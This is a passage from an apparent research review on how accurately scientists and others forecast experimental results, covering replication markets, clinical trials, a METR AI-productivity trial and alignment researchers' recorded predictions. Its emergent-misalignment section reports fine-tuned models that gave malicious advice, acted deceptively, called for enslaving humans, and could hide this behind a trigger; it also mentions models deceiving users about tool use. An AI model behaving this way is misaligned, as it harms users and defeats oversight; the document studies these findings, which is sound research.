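The slope is almost exactly 1, so when a price was 10 points higher, the chance of replication was about 10 points higher too. The constant suggests that every price was about 17 points too high, so a finding priced at 60 percent would have had a 43 percent chance of replicating. A gap this large could be luck with only 41 findings, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the pooled data, in which prices averaged 63 percent and 49 percent of the findings replicated. These traders could tell which findings were more likely to replicate, but they were poorly calibrated, and subtracting a fixed amount from every price would have corrected much of the error.

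A hit rate also doesn't reflect how confident the forecasts were. The Brier score does. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the market on classic studies, the prices scored 0.22 and the survey averages 0.24. A forecaster who gave each of the 28 findings a 57 percent chance, the share that replicated, would have scored 0.245, about the same as the survey.

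### What the forecasters are using

The survey already captured much of what the traders knew. Market prices and survey averages had a correlation of 0.85 in the pooled data, and the gap between their hit rates, 73 against 66 percent, could easily be due to chance. Prices were 0.38 away from the outcome on average, compared with 0.42 for survey averages, because prices moved further from 50 percent. But Gordon and colleagues reduced the survey's error to 0.39 by using the share of participants who thought success more likely than failure as the forecast. The first hour of trading produced 65 percent of the markets' improvement.

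Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small gain in accuracy justifies the cost of running a market. They add that everyone in these projects answered the survey just before trading, which may have made them answer more carefully than they would have in a survey alone. A survey may even be better for predicting effect sizes. *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, 2019) reports that there was little trading in markets on relative effect sizes, whereas the survey's estimates correlated with the results.

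Knowledge of the field seems to help little. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a study, the survey's correct predictions fell from 23 of 40 to 20 of 40, no better than chance. Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou, psychologists in Amsterdam, found some evidence that lay people can tell which social science studies will replicate, as they discuss in Social Science Space's interview *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020). *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compares beginners with more experienced participants, all of whom discussed the claims in groups. The beginners classified 69 percent of the claims correctly and the experienced participants 61 percent, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

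Any reader of a paper can see a finding's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. It reflects both effect size and sample size, shrinking as either grows. In the pooled data, 74 percent of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 percent of those with a higher one. These shares imply that 46 findings were in the first group and 57 in the second. Forecasting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been correct for 34 + 41 = 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets.

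Simple statistics explain why the p-value is so informative. Suppose that the original estimate is unbiased and that the replication has the same sample size. The chance that the replication is significant at the usual 0.05 level is then

Φ((*z* − 1.96) / √2),

where *z* is the original effect divided by its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An original p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a *z* of 1.96 and a chance of 50 percent. A p-value of 0.005 gives a *z* of 2.81 and a chance of 73 percent. The replications in these projects typically had larger samples than the originals, so even the weaker findings should have succeeded more than half the time. Only 28 percent did, which suggests that many of the original estimates were too large. Journals prefer significant results, and a study with a small sample often reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect.

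The p-value rule is less dependable than its overall score suggests. Replication Index applied a 0.005 threshold to the 41 psychology findings and got 26 right, three fewer than the market. It was right on 18 of 22 in the first round of trading but only 8 of 19 in the second. A conference poster by Gordon (2019) reports that the market price predicted replication better than the p-value, and that the two together did better than the price alone. So the traders had useful information beyond the p-value but gave the p-value too little weight.

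The project on COVID-19 preprints allows a more direct comparison, because its organizers set each market's opening price from the original p-value alone. The opening prices classified 76 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 69 percent for the closing prices, after people had traded. The difference probably amounts to only two or three claims, but there is no sign that trading improved on the p-value.

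### New results from SCORE

The largest test so far comes from SCORE, a program of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. In its replication study, 49 percent of the 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

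Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 independent replications. The markets classified 73 percent correctly and the discussion groups 68 percent. These are medians over several ways of scoring the forecasts. The announcement's higher figures, 76 and 78 percent, are for the best-performing metric, so the medians are a better guide to what a new project could expect.

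Both teams had an AUC of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen finding that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. With only 37 test cases, a hit rate of 73 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The new result therefore agrees with the older ones but adds little precision.

SCORE also tested whether software could predict which claims would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the program's three automated systems failed to tell replicable claims from the others. Adding human traders may help, since Chakravorti (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that markets with both human and automated traders mostly matched or beat markets with only automated traders.

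A public competition has had better results than SCORE's own systems. In the first round, ten teams forecast 132 claims, and none had a Brier score below 0.25. In the second round, teams could learn from the first round's outcomes, and all fifteen beat 0.25 on 130 new claims, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that their median accuracy was still only 63 percent. In the third round, eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25 on 41 claims from health research. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the decline was partly due to a lower replication rate, which fell to 46 percent from 52 and 55 percent in the earlier rounds, so teams that had learned the old base rate were too optimistic. The results for all three rounds use each team's best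 model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they look somewhat better than the results of a single model submitted in advance would.

Some of the forecasters' errors may come from the replications themselves. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions of success to SCORE's replications and found success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often don't provide enough information for a firm conclusion. Replication forecasts therefore have a noise floor too. If a replication has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a forecaster who correctly believes the effect is real and predicts success will still be wrong one time in ten.

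There is less evidence from biology. Amaral (2020), in *Can we predict the reproducibility of biomedical studies?*, invited researchers to forecast 20 experiments that the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative planned to repeat, first in a survey and then in a market that paid in gift cards. The initiative has since released its replication results as a preprint (Bradford, *Brazilian Scientists Evaluate Reproducibility in Biomedical Research*), so those forecasts can now be scored.

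### Cancer researchers did worse than guessing

An earlier study in biology found much poorer forecasts than those in social science. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers about six mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was repeating. On average, the researchers gave a 75 percent chance that a replication would again be statistically significant and a 50 percent chance that it would find an effect of the original size. Results were available for five of the six experiments, and none met either criterion. If each replication had an independent 75 percent chance of being significant, all five would fail about once in a thousand times.

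When forecasting whether replications would reach statistical significance, the researchers had a mean Brier score of 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Only 4 percent of them scored better than 0.25. Benjamin and colleagues mention an already published report that the drug company Amgen had failed to reproduce 89 percent of the preclinical cancer studies it tried. Someone who had used Amgen's 11 percent success rate as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.012.

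Benjamin and colleagues had found some of the researchers through their publications on the topic of a particular experiment. These researchers were more optimistic about the experiment on their own topic, and their forecasts of significance were less accurate, with a mean score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 on the other experiments (lower is better). Greater confidence was also associated with worse scores. But researchers with more highly cited work gave lower forecasts, which were more accurate. On the three experiments that 58 trainees also forecast, the experts did better than the trainees, scoring 0.43 on significance compared with 0.51.

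The study covered only five experiments, and because none replicated, it could not test whether researchers would have given higher probabilities to successes than to failures. It could show only that their forecasts were far too high overall. Critics also considered two of the replications uninterpretable and argued that fixed protocols had kept the laboratories from adapting when problems came up. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers were too optimistic both because they trusted the original findings too much and because they underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to repeat the work, which can be difficult even when the finding is true.

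### Forecasting results that nobody has seen

Someone who forecasts a replication knows that the effect has already appeared once and how strong the evidence was. Dreber and colleagues estimated how much this first result matters by using the market prices and the studies' statistical power to calculate how likely each hypothesis was to be true at different stages. The median was 9 percent before the original study and 56 percent after it. After the replication, it rose to 98 percent for findings that replicated and fell to 6 percent for those that did not. The first two figures may be too high because the prices probably were. A researcher forecasting the original studies would have faced mostly false hypotheses, with no p-values to help identify the true ones.

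Viganola and colleagues tested forecasts in that harder situation. Another DARPA program was preparing experiments on what motivates groups to innovate, using an online game called Boomtown. The experiments tested established theories with a new design, so there was no original study to repeat. Thirty-nine people, mostly academics, took a survey and traded on 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the expected direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative.

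The data supported 6 of the 22 hypotheses, or 27 percent, while the market's average closing price was 58 percent. Five of the six supported hypotheses closed above 50 percent, and the sixth, whose effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, closed at 48 percent. But ten of the sixteen unsupported hypotheses also closed above 50 percent, so the market was right on 11 of 22, as many as random guessing would be expected to get. Answering "no" every time would have got 16 right. The market's mean Brier score was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Traders gave their second-highest price, 81 percent, to a hypothesis whose measured effect was 0.04 standard deviations.

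They were no better at predicting effect sizes. Most of the effects were close to zero, but three were about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. The market's forecasts were all between −0.18 and 0.80. Their correlation with the measured effects was 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the yes-or-no outcomes, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the traders knew nothing. If the true correlation had been as high as in the replication markets, the team would have had an 83 percent chance of detecting it with 22 hypotheses at the 0.05 level, but only 51 percent at the stricter level it had chosen. When Viganola and colleagues used average prices from the second half of the trading period, the correlation rose to 0.48, which they call suggestive. The requirement for support was also unfamiliar and stricter than ordinary significance, which may explain some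 of the traders' excess optimism.

New results are sometimes easier to predict than this. Viganola and colleagues cite an earlier project in which survey forecasts of effect sizes in new studies correlated at 0.71 with the results. In the button-pressing experiment, the experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results, but those experts had seen three results from the same task. An alignment team planning a new kind of experiment usually has no published p-value and may have no comparable result either. Its forecasts could easily be less accurate than those of the replication markets, which were right 73 percent of the time. A pilot run or a count of how often similar experiments have worked might help the team more than a market would.

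## How well people predict studies of their own

Most of the forecasters so far judged other people's experiments, and fewer studies have asked people to forecast an experiment they were running or taking part in. These forecasts were usually too optimistic, for at least three possible reasons. People may have a stake in the result and believe what they want to be true. They may focus on the details of their own plan and neglect the base rate, which is how often similar plans have failed. Or they may have picked the idea because it looked better than the alternatives, in which case some of its apparent promise was probably luck. An alignment team would need to know which of these applies to it, because a remedy for one may not fix another. Asking outsiders could correct for a stake in the result, for example, but outsiders can neglect base rates too.

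### Investigators and their clinical trials

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the scientists in charge of trials to forecast their own results. Three of these researchers had also run the study in which cancer researchers did worse than guessing.

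The team emailed the investigators of 4,443 trials within about six months of the trial's entry in a public register, and 740 answered. Each gave separate probabilities that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, recruit as many patients as planned, and close by the date first registered. Once results were available, the team scored every forecast it could check.

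| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | Actual rate | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score of the historical base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closure on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators predicted the scientific result no better than someone who always says 50 percent, and they did much worse on recruitment and timing. Their timing forecasts were almost uninformative. Of the trials they thought more likely than not to close on time, 14 percent did, about the same as among all the trials.

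The investigators knew something about the science. Their forecasts of a significant benefit had an AUC of 0.76, as high as that of the two teams that forecast replications for SCORE. But poor calibration canceled this advantage by adding 0.064 to their Brier score. Correcting the probabilities afterwards would have lowered the score to about 0.19.

Some of the optimism may have been insincere. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that investigators may feel they should sound confident about their own trials. The investigators received no payment for accuracy, and only one in six replied.

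The investigators' forecasts of timing are what we would expect if they neglected the base rate. Of the comparable trials in the register that had finished, 27 percent had finished on time, but the investigators gave their own trials a 72 percent chance on average. A stake in the result would also explain this gap, and the study can't separate the two explanations because no outsiders forecast the same trials.

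A smaller study, *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2020), included both co-investigators on the trial and independent neurologists. It asked 71 neurologists to forecast three trials that were about to close, on stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. The two groups were about equally accurate, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. Both groups did badly. Only 18 percent of the neurologists beat a noncommittal forecast, and only 44 percent gave 95 percent ranges that contained the actual outcomes. This is evidence that having a stake in a trial is not the main cause of poor forecasts, but it comes from only three trials, and a co-investigator may have less to lose than the person in charge.

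Another comparison gives some support to the stake explanation. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, 148 cancer experts made 1,217 forecasts for 25 trials. Each expert made about eight forecasts, so most must have concerned other people's work. The experts were slightly worse than the investigators at telling successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73, but they were much better calibrated. Miscalibration added only 0.01 to their Brier score of 0.21 or 0.22. If the stake explanation is right, people without a stake should be better calibrated. However, the experts and the investigators forecast different trials, and the experts' trials may have been easier to predict.

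Machine learning researchers are also optimistic about their own work. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Shah, 2022) reports a survey of authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The median author gave their paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25 percent. The authors could have looked up earlier acceptance rates, so they gave the base rate too little weight. Here too, wanting a good outcome may have biased their forecasts. Acceptance also depends on reviewers, who are harder to predict than some experiments. When authors ranked their own papers by scientific contribution, the reviewers' decisions contradicted the ranking about a third of the time, and co-authors disagreed with each other about as often.

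### Misjudging the power of a design

Even a researcher who is right about a treatment can overestimate the chance that a trial will show a significant benefit. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real and as large as the researchers assume. Benjamin and colleagues point out that investigators whose trial has 80 percent power should therefore rarely put their chance of success above 80 percent. Yet 22 percent of the investigators put their chance of a significant benefit at 90 percent or higher.

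Psychologists often assume that their studies have much more power than they do. Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers’ Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, asked 291 psychologists about a typical study. 169 of them described their own research and the rest described studies they review, with very similar answers. On average, they expected an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, considered 80 percent power acceptable, and thought that about 35 people per group was enough. With that effect and group size, a study has only 35 percent power, and it would need 105 people per group to reach 80 percent.

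An error this large can ruin a forecast. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05,

chance of a significant result = (chance the effect is real × power) + (chance it is not × 0.05).

A researcher who is 70 percent sure of a hypothesis and assumes 80 percent power should forecast a 58 percent chance of a significant result. If the power is really 35 percent, the correct forecast is 26 percent. The researcher would seem badly overconfident about the hypothesis even if 70 percent was the right level of confidence.

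Respondents to the first survey said how much statistical power they would accept, but some may have known that their own studies fell short of it. In a second survey, Bakker and colleagues therefore gave 214 psychologists specific designs and asked them to estimate the power. They also asked how many people a study would need for 80 percent power. When the effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, 89 percent of the psychologists overestimated the power.

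| Effect size | Average guess | People actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 216 | 788 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 52 |

In the second survey, the psychologists greatly overestimated power for small effects, were about right for medium ones and underestimated it for large ones. They had no stake in these designs and had not chosen them, so neither wishful thinking nor their choice of designs explains the errors. Wishful thinking would also have made them overestimate power in all three cases. Instead, they didn't adjust their guesses enough for the size of the effect. Software can calculate power exactly, but in the first survey, respondents who said they generally did such calculations described studies with hardly more power than those of other respondents, 46 percent compared with 42 percent.

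### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI coding tools run between February and June 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR collected forecasts from both the developers and outsiders, and also asked the developers afterwards what they believed.

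For each task, the developers first forecast how long it would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The team also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the study and paid them based on how accurate their forecasts were.

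| Source | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval from +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after months of work they still believed it had taken about 80.

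The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, so their forecasts were not poor in general. Developers find out how long a task took, so they can learn to predict that. But they never see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so they can keep a false belief about the tool for a long time. Alignment researchers who have trained many models with some technique, but few comparable models without it, could be wrong about the technique for the same reason.

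The developers' optimism may have contributed to the slowdown. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism among five likely causes. The developers were free to ignore the AI tools whenever they expected no benefit, but those who expected AI to help may have used it on tasks where it slowed them down.

The forecasters' most likely mistake was treating two earlier experiments as comparable to this one. Those experiments had found that AI made coding tasks 21 and 56 percent faster, but they used artificial tasks that required little knowledge of an existing project. Neglect of the base rate doesn't fit well as an explanation, because someone who relied on past results would also have forecast a speedup. A stake in the result can't be the main explanation either, because outsiders were even more optimistic than the people doing the work. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI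 companies and may have wanted the tools to look good, but the economists gave almost the same forecast.

The 19 percent slowdown does not describe current AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR (2026) therefore considered the data unreliable and began to redesign the experiment.

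Later evidence also points to a speedup. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far off the developers' beliefs had been. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomized pilot, gave researchers one of two Claude models and eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much faster researchers work with either one than without AI.

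METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. AI tools therefore probably save developers time now, but these studies don't reliably show how much.

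### Why the best-looking idea disappoints

A team can be disappointed by its chosen project even if nobody is biased. Suppose an alignment team has three ideas for making a model less deceptive, and each would really cut the rate of deceptive answers by 5 percentage points. The team tests each idea in a small pilot. The pilots are right on average, but chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, so they might show cuts of 2, 4 and 9 points. The team chooses the third idea, forecasts a cut of 9 points, and gets about 5 in the full experiment.

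The three pilot results average exactly 5, so as a group they were not too optimistic. The team was disappointed because it chose the idea whose pilot had been luckiest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options (3.4 points in the example) and 1.54 with ten (6.2 points).

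The effect shrinks when some ideas really are better than others, because luck then plays a smaller part in which idea wins. The next table applies figures from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* to the example. The original paper greatly understated the disappointment when ideas differ in quality.

| True gap between each idea and the next best | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best idea |
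|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.4 points | 33% (all equal) |
| 4 points | 2.2 points | 73% |
| 8 points | 0.8 points | 92% |
| 12 points | 0.3 points | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. If the true effects of similar ideas have an average of *m* and a variance of *T*, and the pilot's error has a variance of *V*, then

adjusted estimate = *m* + (*T* / (*T* + *V*)) × (pilot result − *m*).

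Suppose that similar ideas have cut deception by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the pilot result of 9 points has a standard error of 4. The forecast should then move 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36, of the way from the average to the pilot result, which gives 6.4 points. Asking outsiders would not make this correction by itself, because they would also forecast 9 if they saw only the winning pilot and took it at face value.

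The clinical investigators presumably chose the treatments that looked most promising, which could explain some of their optimism about those treatments. Such selection is a poor explanation for their forecasts of timing, where the gap was largest, because few people choose a trial for its chance of closing on schedule. It does not explain the METR result either, because the developers forecast every task before the coin flip. DellaVigna and Vivalt studied outsiders who were too optimistic despite having no personal stake, but the researchers whose projects these outsiders forecast may also have picked their most promising ideas.

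None of these studies measured selection directly. To do so, researchers would have to record forecasts for the ideas they rejected as well as the one they chose, and then test some of the rejected ideas.

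## What alignment researchers' recorded predictions show

Alignment research has much smaller records of forecasts than economics, psychology or medicine, and most of the alignment records have no overall score. The main ones cover forecasts about a discovery that surprised the field, a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes, and how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave once people used it.

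### A discovery that few expected

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues announced that they had discovered emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects. They had fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the models then sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the team's account and other researchers' reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

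Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, caused some misalignment without any code. The team could also hide the effect by training a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, because the model then misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

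Betley explained that the team found this by accident. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe behavior it has learned. As part of that project, they also asked the models to rate their own alignment with human values, and the ratings were much lower than expected. The team then checked whether the ratings were accurate.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, which included the real ones among other plausible ones. Evans reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' hostility to humans and their mentions of Hitler. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, describe the survey as preregistered and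 say that the experts failed to predict the result.

The survey was a good defense against hindsight bias. After the announcement, some people wrote that the result was obvious, and Evans could reply that researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected it. One critic conceded the point and said he disagreed with those researchers. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. Mowshowitz considered this prediction correct but too general to deserve much credit.

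Mixing the real results with others was also sensible. If the team had asked only about a model that praises Hitler after learning to write bad code, respondents could have guessed from the question alone that something similar had happened.

It is much harder to say how badly the experts did, because Evans's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings, and the abstract by Soligo and colleagues adds no figures. The ratings of the invented results matter as much as those of the real ones. If respondents found the real results no more surprising than the invented ones, they could not tell the two apart on this list. If they found the real results much more surprising, they had a mistaken idea of how training works, which would be worse.

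Ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so they can't show whether a forecaster was well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives each of fifty strange results a 2 percent chance should expect one of them to occur on average, and will be surprised when it does. The team also ran the survey because it already had a strange result to ask about. Researchers who failed to foresee that result might still predict ordinary experiments well.

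Soligo and colleagues later worked out part of the explanation. A model can learn to give bad answers in just one area, but only if training includes an extra penalty. General misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same examples. Anyone who reads this explanation first may find the original result unsurprising, and will have trouble judging what they would have forecast in 2024.

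### The maze predictions

In 2023, a team led by the alignment researcher Alex Turner recorded predictions about its own experiments as it ran them. The team studied a network that other researchers had trained to move a simulated mouse through mazes. In training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network could therefore have learned to look for cheese, to go to the top right, or to do some of both. Turner favored shard theory, according to which a trained agent has several goals that become active in different situations.

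Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023), in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, explain that each member of the team wrote down predictions to guard against hindsight bias and to notice real surprises. Before releasing their results, they also published a questionnaire, describing the training and asking readers for probabilities on several dozen statements. They encouraged readers to post their answers publicly before looking at anyone else's. They also promised to publish whatever they had found, so that readers would not take publication as a sign of success.

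Another post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), reported the results. Three topics show how accurate the readers' answers were.

For one question, five readers estimated the probability that the network had a single goal that it planned for. Their answers were 0.5, 10, 10, 10 and 80 percent. Turner and colleagues concluded that it had not learned a single goal, so four of the five had correctly considered one unlikely, and the fifth had a Brier score of 0.64. Readers also had to divide the remaining probability between "several contextually activated goals" and "something else weirder". Their answers for "something else weirder" ranged from 5 to 99 percent. The team found that the mouse's goals were richer than a combination of seeking cheese and seeking the corner, which could count as either option.

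The reader who answered 99 percent declined to give a number for the other option because it depended on the definition. Where a statement began with "We will conclude that", the reader wrote "conclude what you want". The complaint was fair, because the people who would decide whether such a forecast had come true also had a favored theory.

Readers also gave the probability that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75 percent of random mazes, by changing at most 0.01 percent of the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while choosing a move. Five readers answered 1, 10, 15, 35 and 40 percent. The team attracted the mouse to chosen places by changing one of the 32,768 activations in one layer, or 0.003 percent. This worked reliably toward the upper right and less well elsewhere. The readers probably overestimated how much editing the network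 needed, but their forecasts cannot be scored against the 75 percent threshold because Turner and colleagues did not measure how often the method worked.

Turner himself had a hunch that this experiment would work, but he ran it before writing down a forecast. The experiment produced one of the project's main results. If researchers skip the forecast when they are most excited, their records will mostly cover their less exciting experiments.

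The questionnaire also asked what would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese in mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. One reader gave probabilities for ten possible factors. The team statistically analyzed 10,000 mazes and found that four of the ten helped predict the mouse's choice.

| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when ... | Reader's probability | Result |
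|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the fork in a straight line | 70% | True |
| the cheese is closer to the fork along the path | 73% | True |
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | True, and the strongest factor |
| the fork is closer to the top-right area in a straight line | 40% | False: the effect went the other way |

The team had expected the last statement to be true, so the reader, an outsider, did better on it than the people running the experiment. The reader's Brier score on these four forecasts is 0.08, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. But the reader had also given 80 percent or more to three of the other six factors, and the team dropped all six because they added nothing to its predictions. If each dropped factor counts as a false statement, the reader's score for all ten becomes 0.29, which is worse than answering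 50 percent. The questionnaire had no rule for resolving a factor that turned out to be redundant, so the answers can be scored either way.

### Turner's own probabilities

Turner published his own probabilities about a technique the team had tried early on. The team recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Turner forecast how far this kind of editing would extend, and revised his forecasts twice as results came in.

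| Forecast | Early in the project | March 4, 2023 | March 9, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from an earlier paper | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

Anthropic later released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had altered its activations. Turner then claimed credit for his forecast in a comment under the 2023 post, describing it as a 60 percent chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

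He deserves some credit, since he had seen the technique work on only a few mazes when he made the forecast. However, the recorded statement was narrower than the one he remembered, and in 2023 he had said that whether the technique would work well or reliably was another question entirely. His score also depends on the date of the forecast. If the statement is true, the Brier score is 0.16 for the original 60 percent, 0.42 for the 35 percent of March 4, and 0.12 for the 65 percent of March 9. In any case, a single forecast of 60 percent is very little evidence of anyone's skill, because someone with no knowledge might have said 50.

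The team promised to post its own answers to the questionnaire in a retrospective, and Turner and colleagues repeated that they would review their predictions. Neither post scores the full set of predictions, and the copy of the questionnaire on Turner's website omits the promise. One reader asked whether the team had written down what it would expect if a given assumption proved false. The reader argued that without this, researchers can explain away a wrong prediction and keep whichever assumption they like best. This is a weakness in a project built around one theory, and a list of probabilities alone does not fix it.

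### Forecasts from a simulated release

All of these forecasts came from people's judgment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed procedure to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehavior is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The same checks on real conversations with the new model then show how often it actually occurs.

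The team applied this method to GPT-5.4 and preregistered three hypotheses, two of which compared the simulation with simpler methods. One was to assume that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as in the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", messages from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of misbehavior, the team worked out how results on these prompts related to real rates in earlier models, and used that relationship to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. This was possible for only nine kinds, all involving prohibited content.

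| Preregistered hypothesis | Categories in which the simulation did better | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation is more accurate than assuming no change | 11 of 20 | Not supported (*p* = 0.66) |
| The simulation is more accurate than Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | Supported (*p* = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misbehavior appears in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | | Consistent with the audit |

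The support for the second hypothesis is weak. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if each category were equally likely to favor either method. Nine categories allow only 512 combinations, and the reported *p*-value corresponds to 24 of them. If one more category had contradicted the hypothesis, the *p*-value could easily have risen above 0.05.

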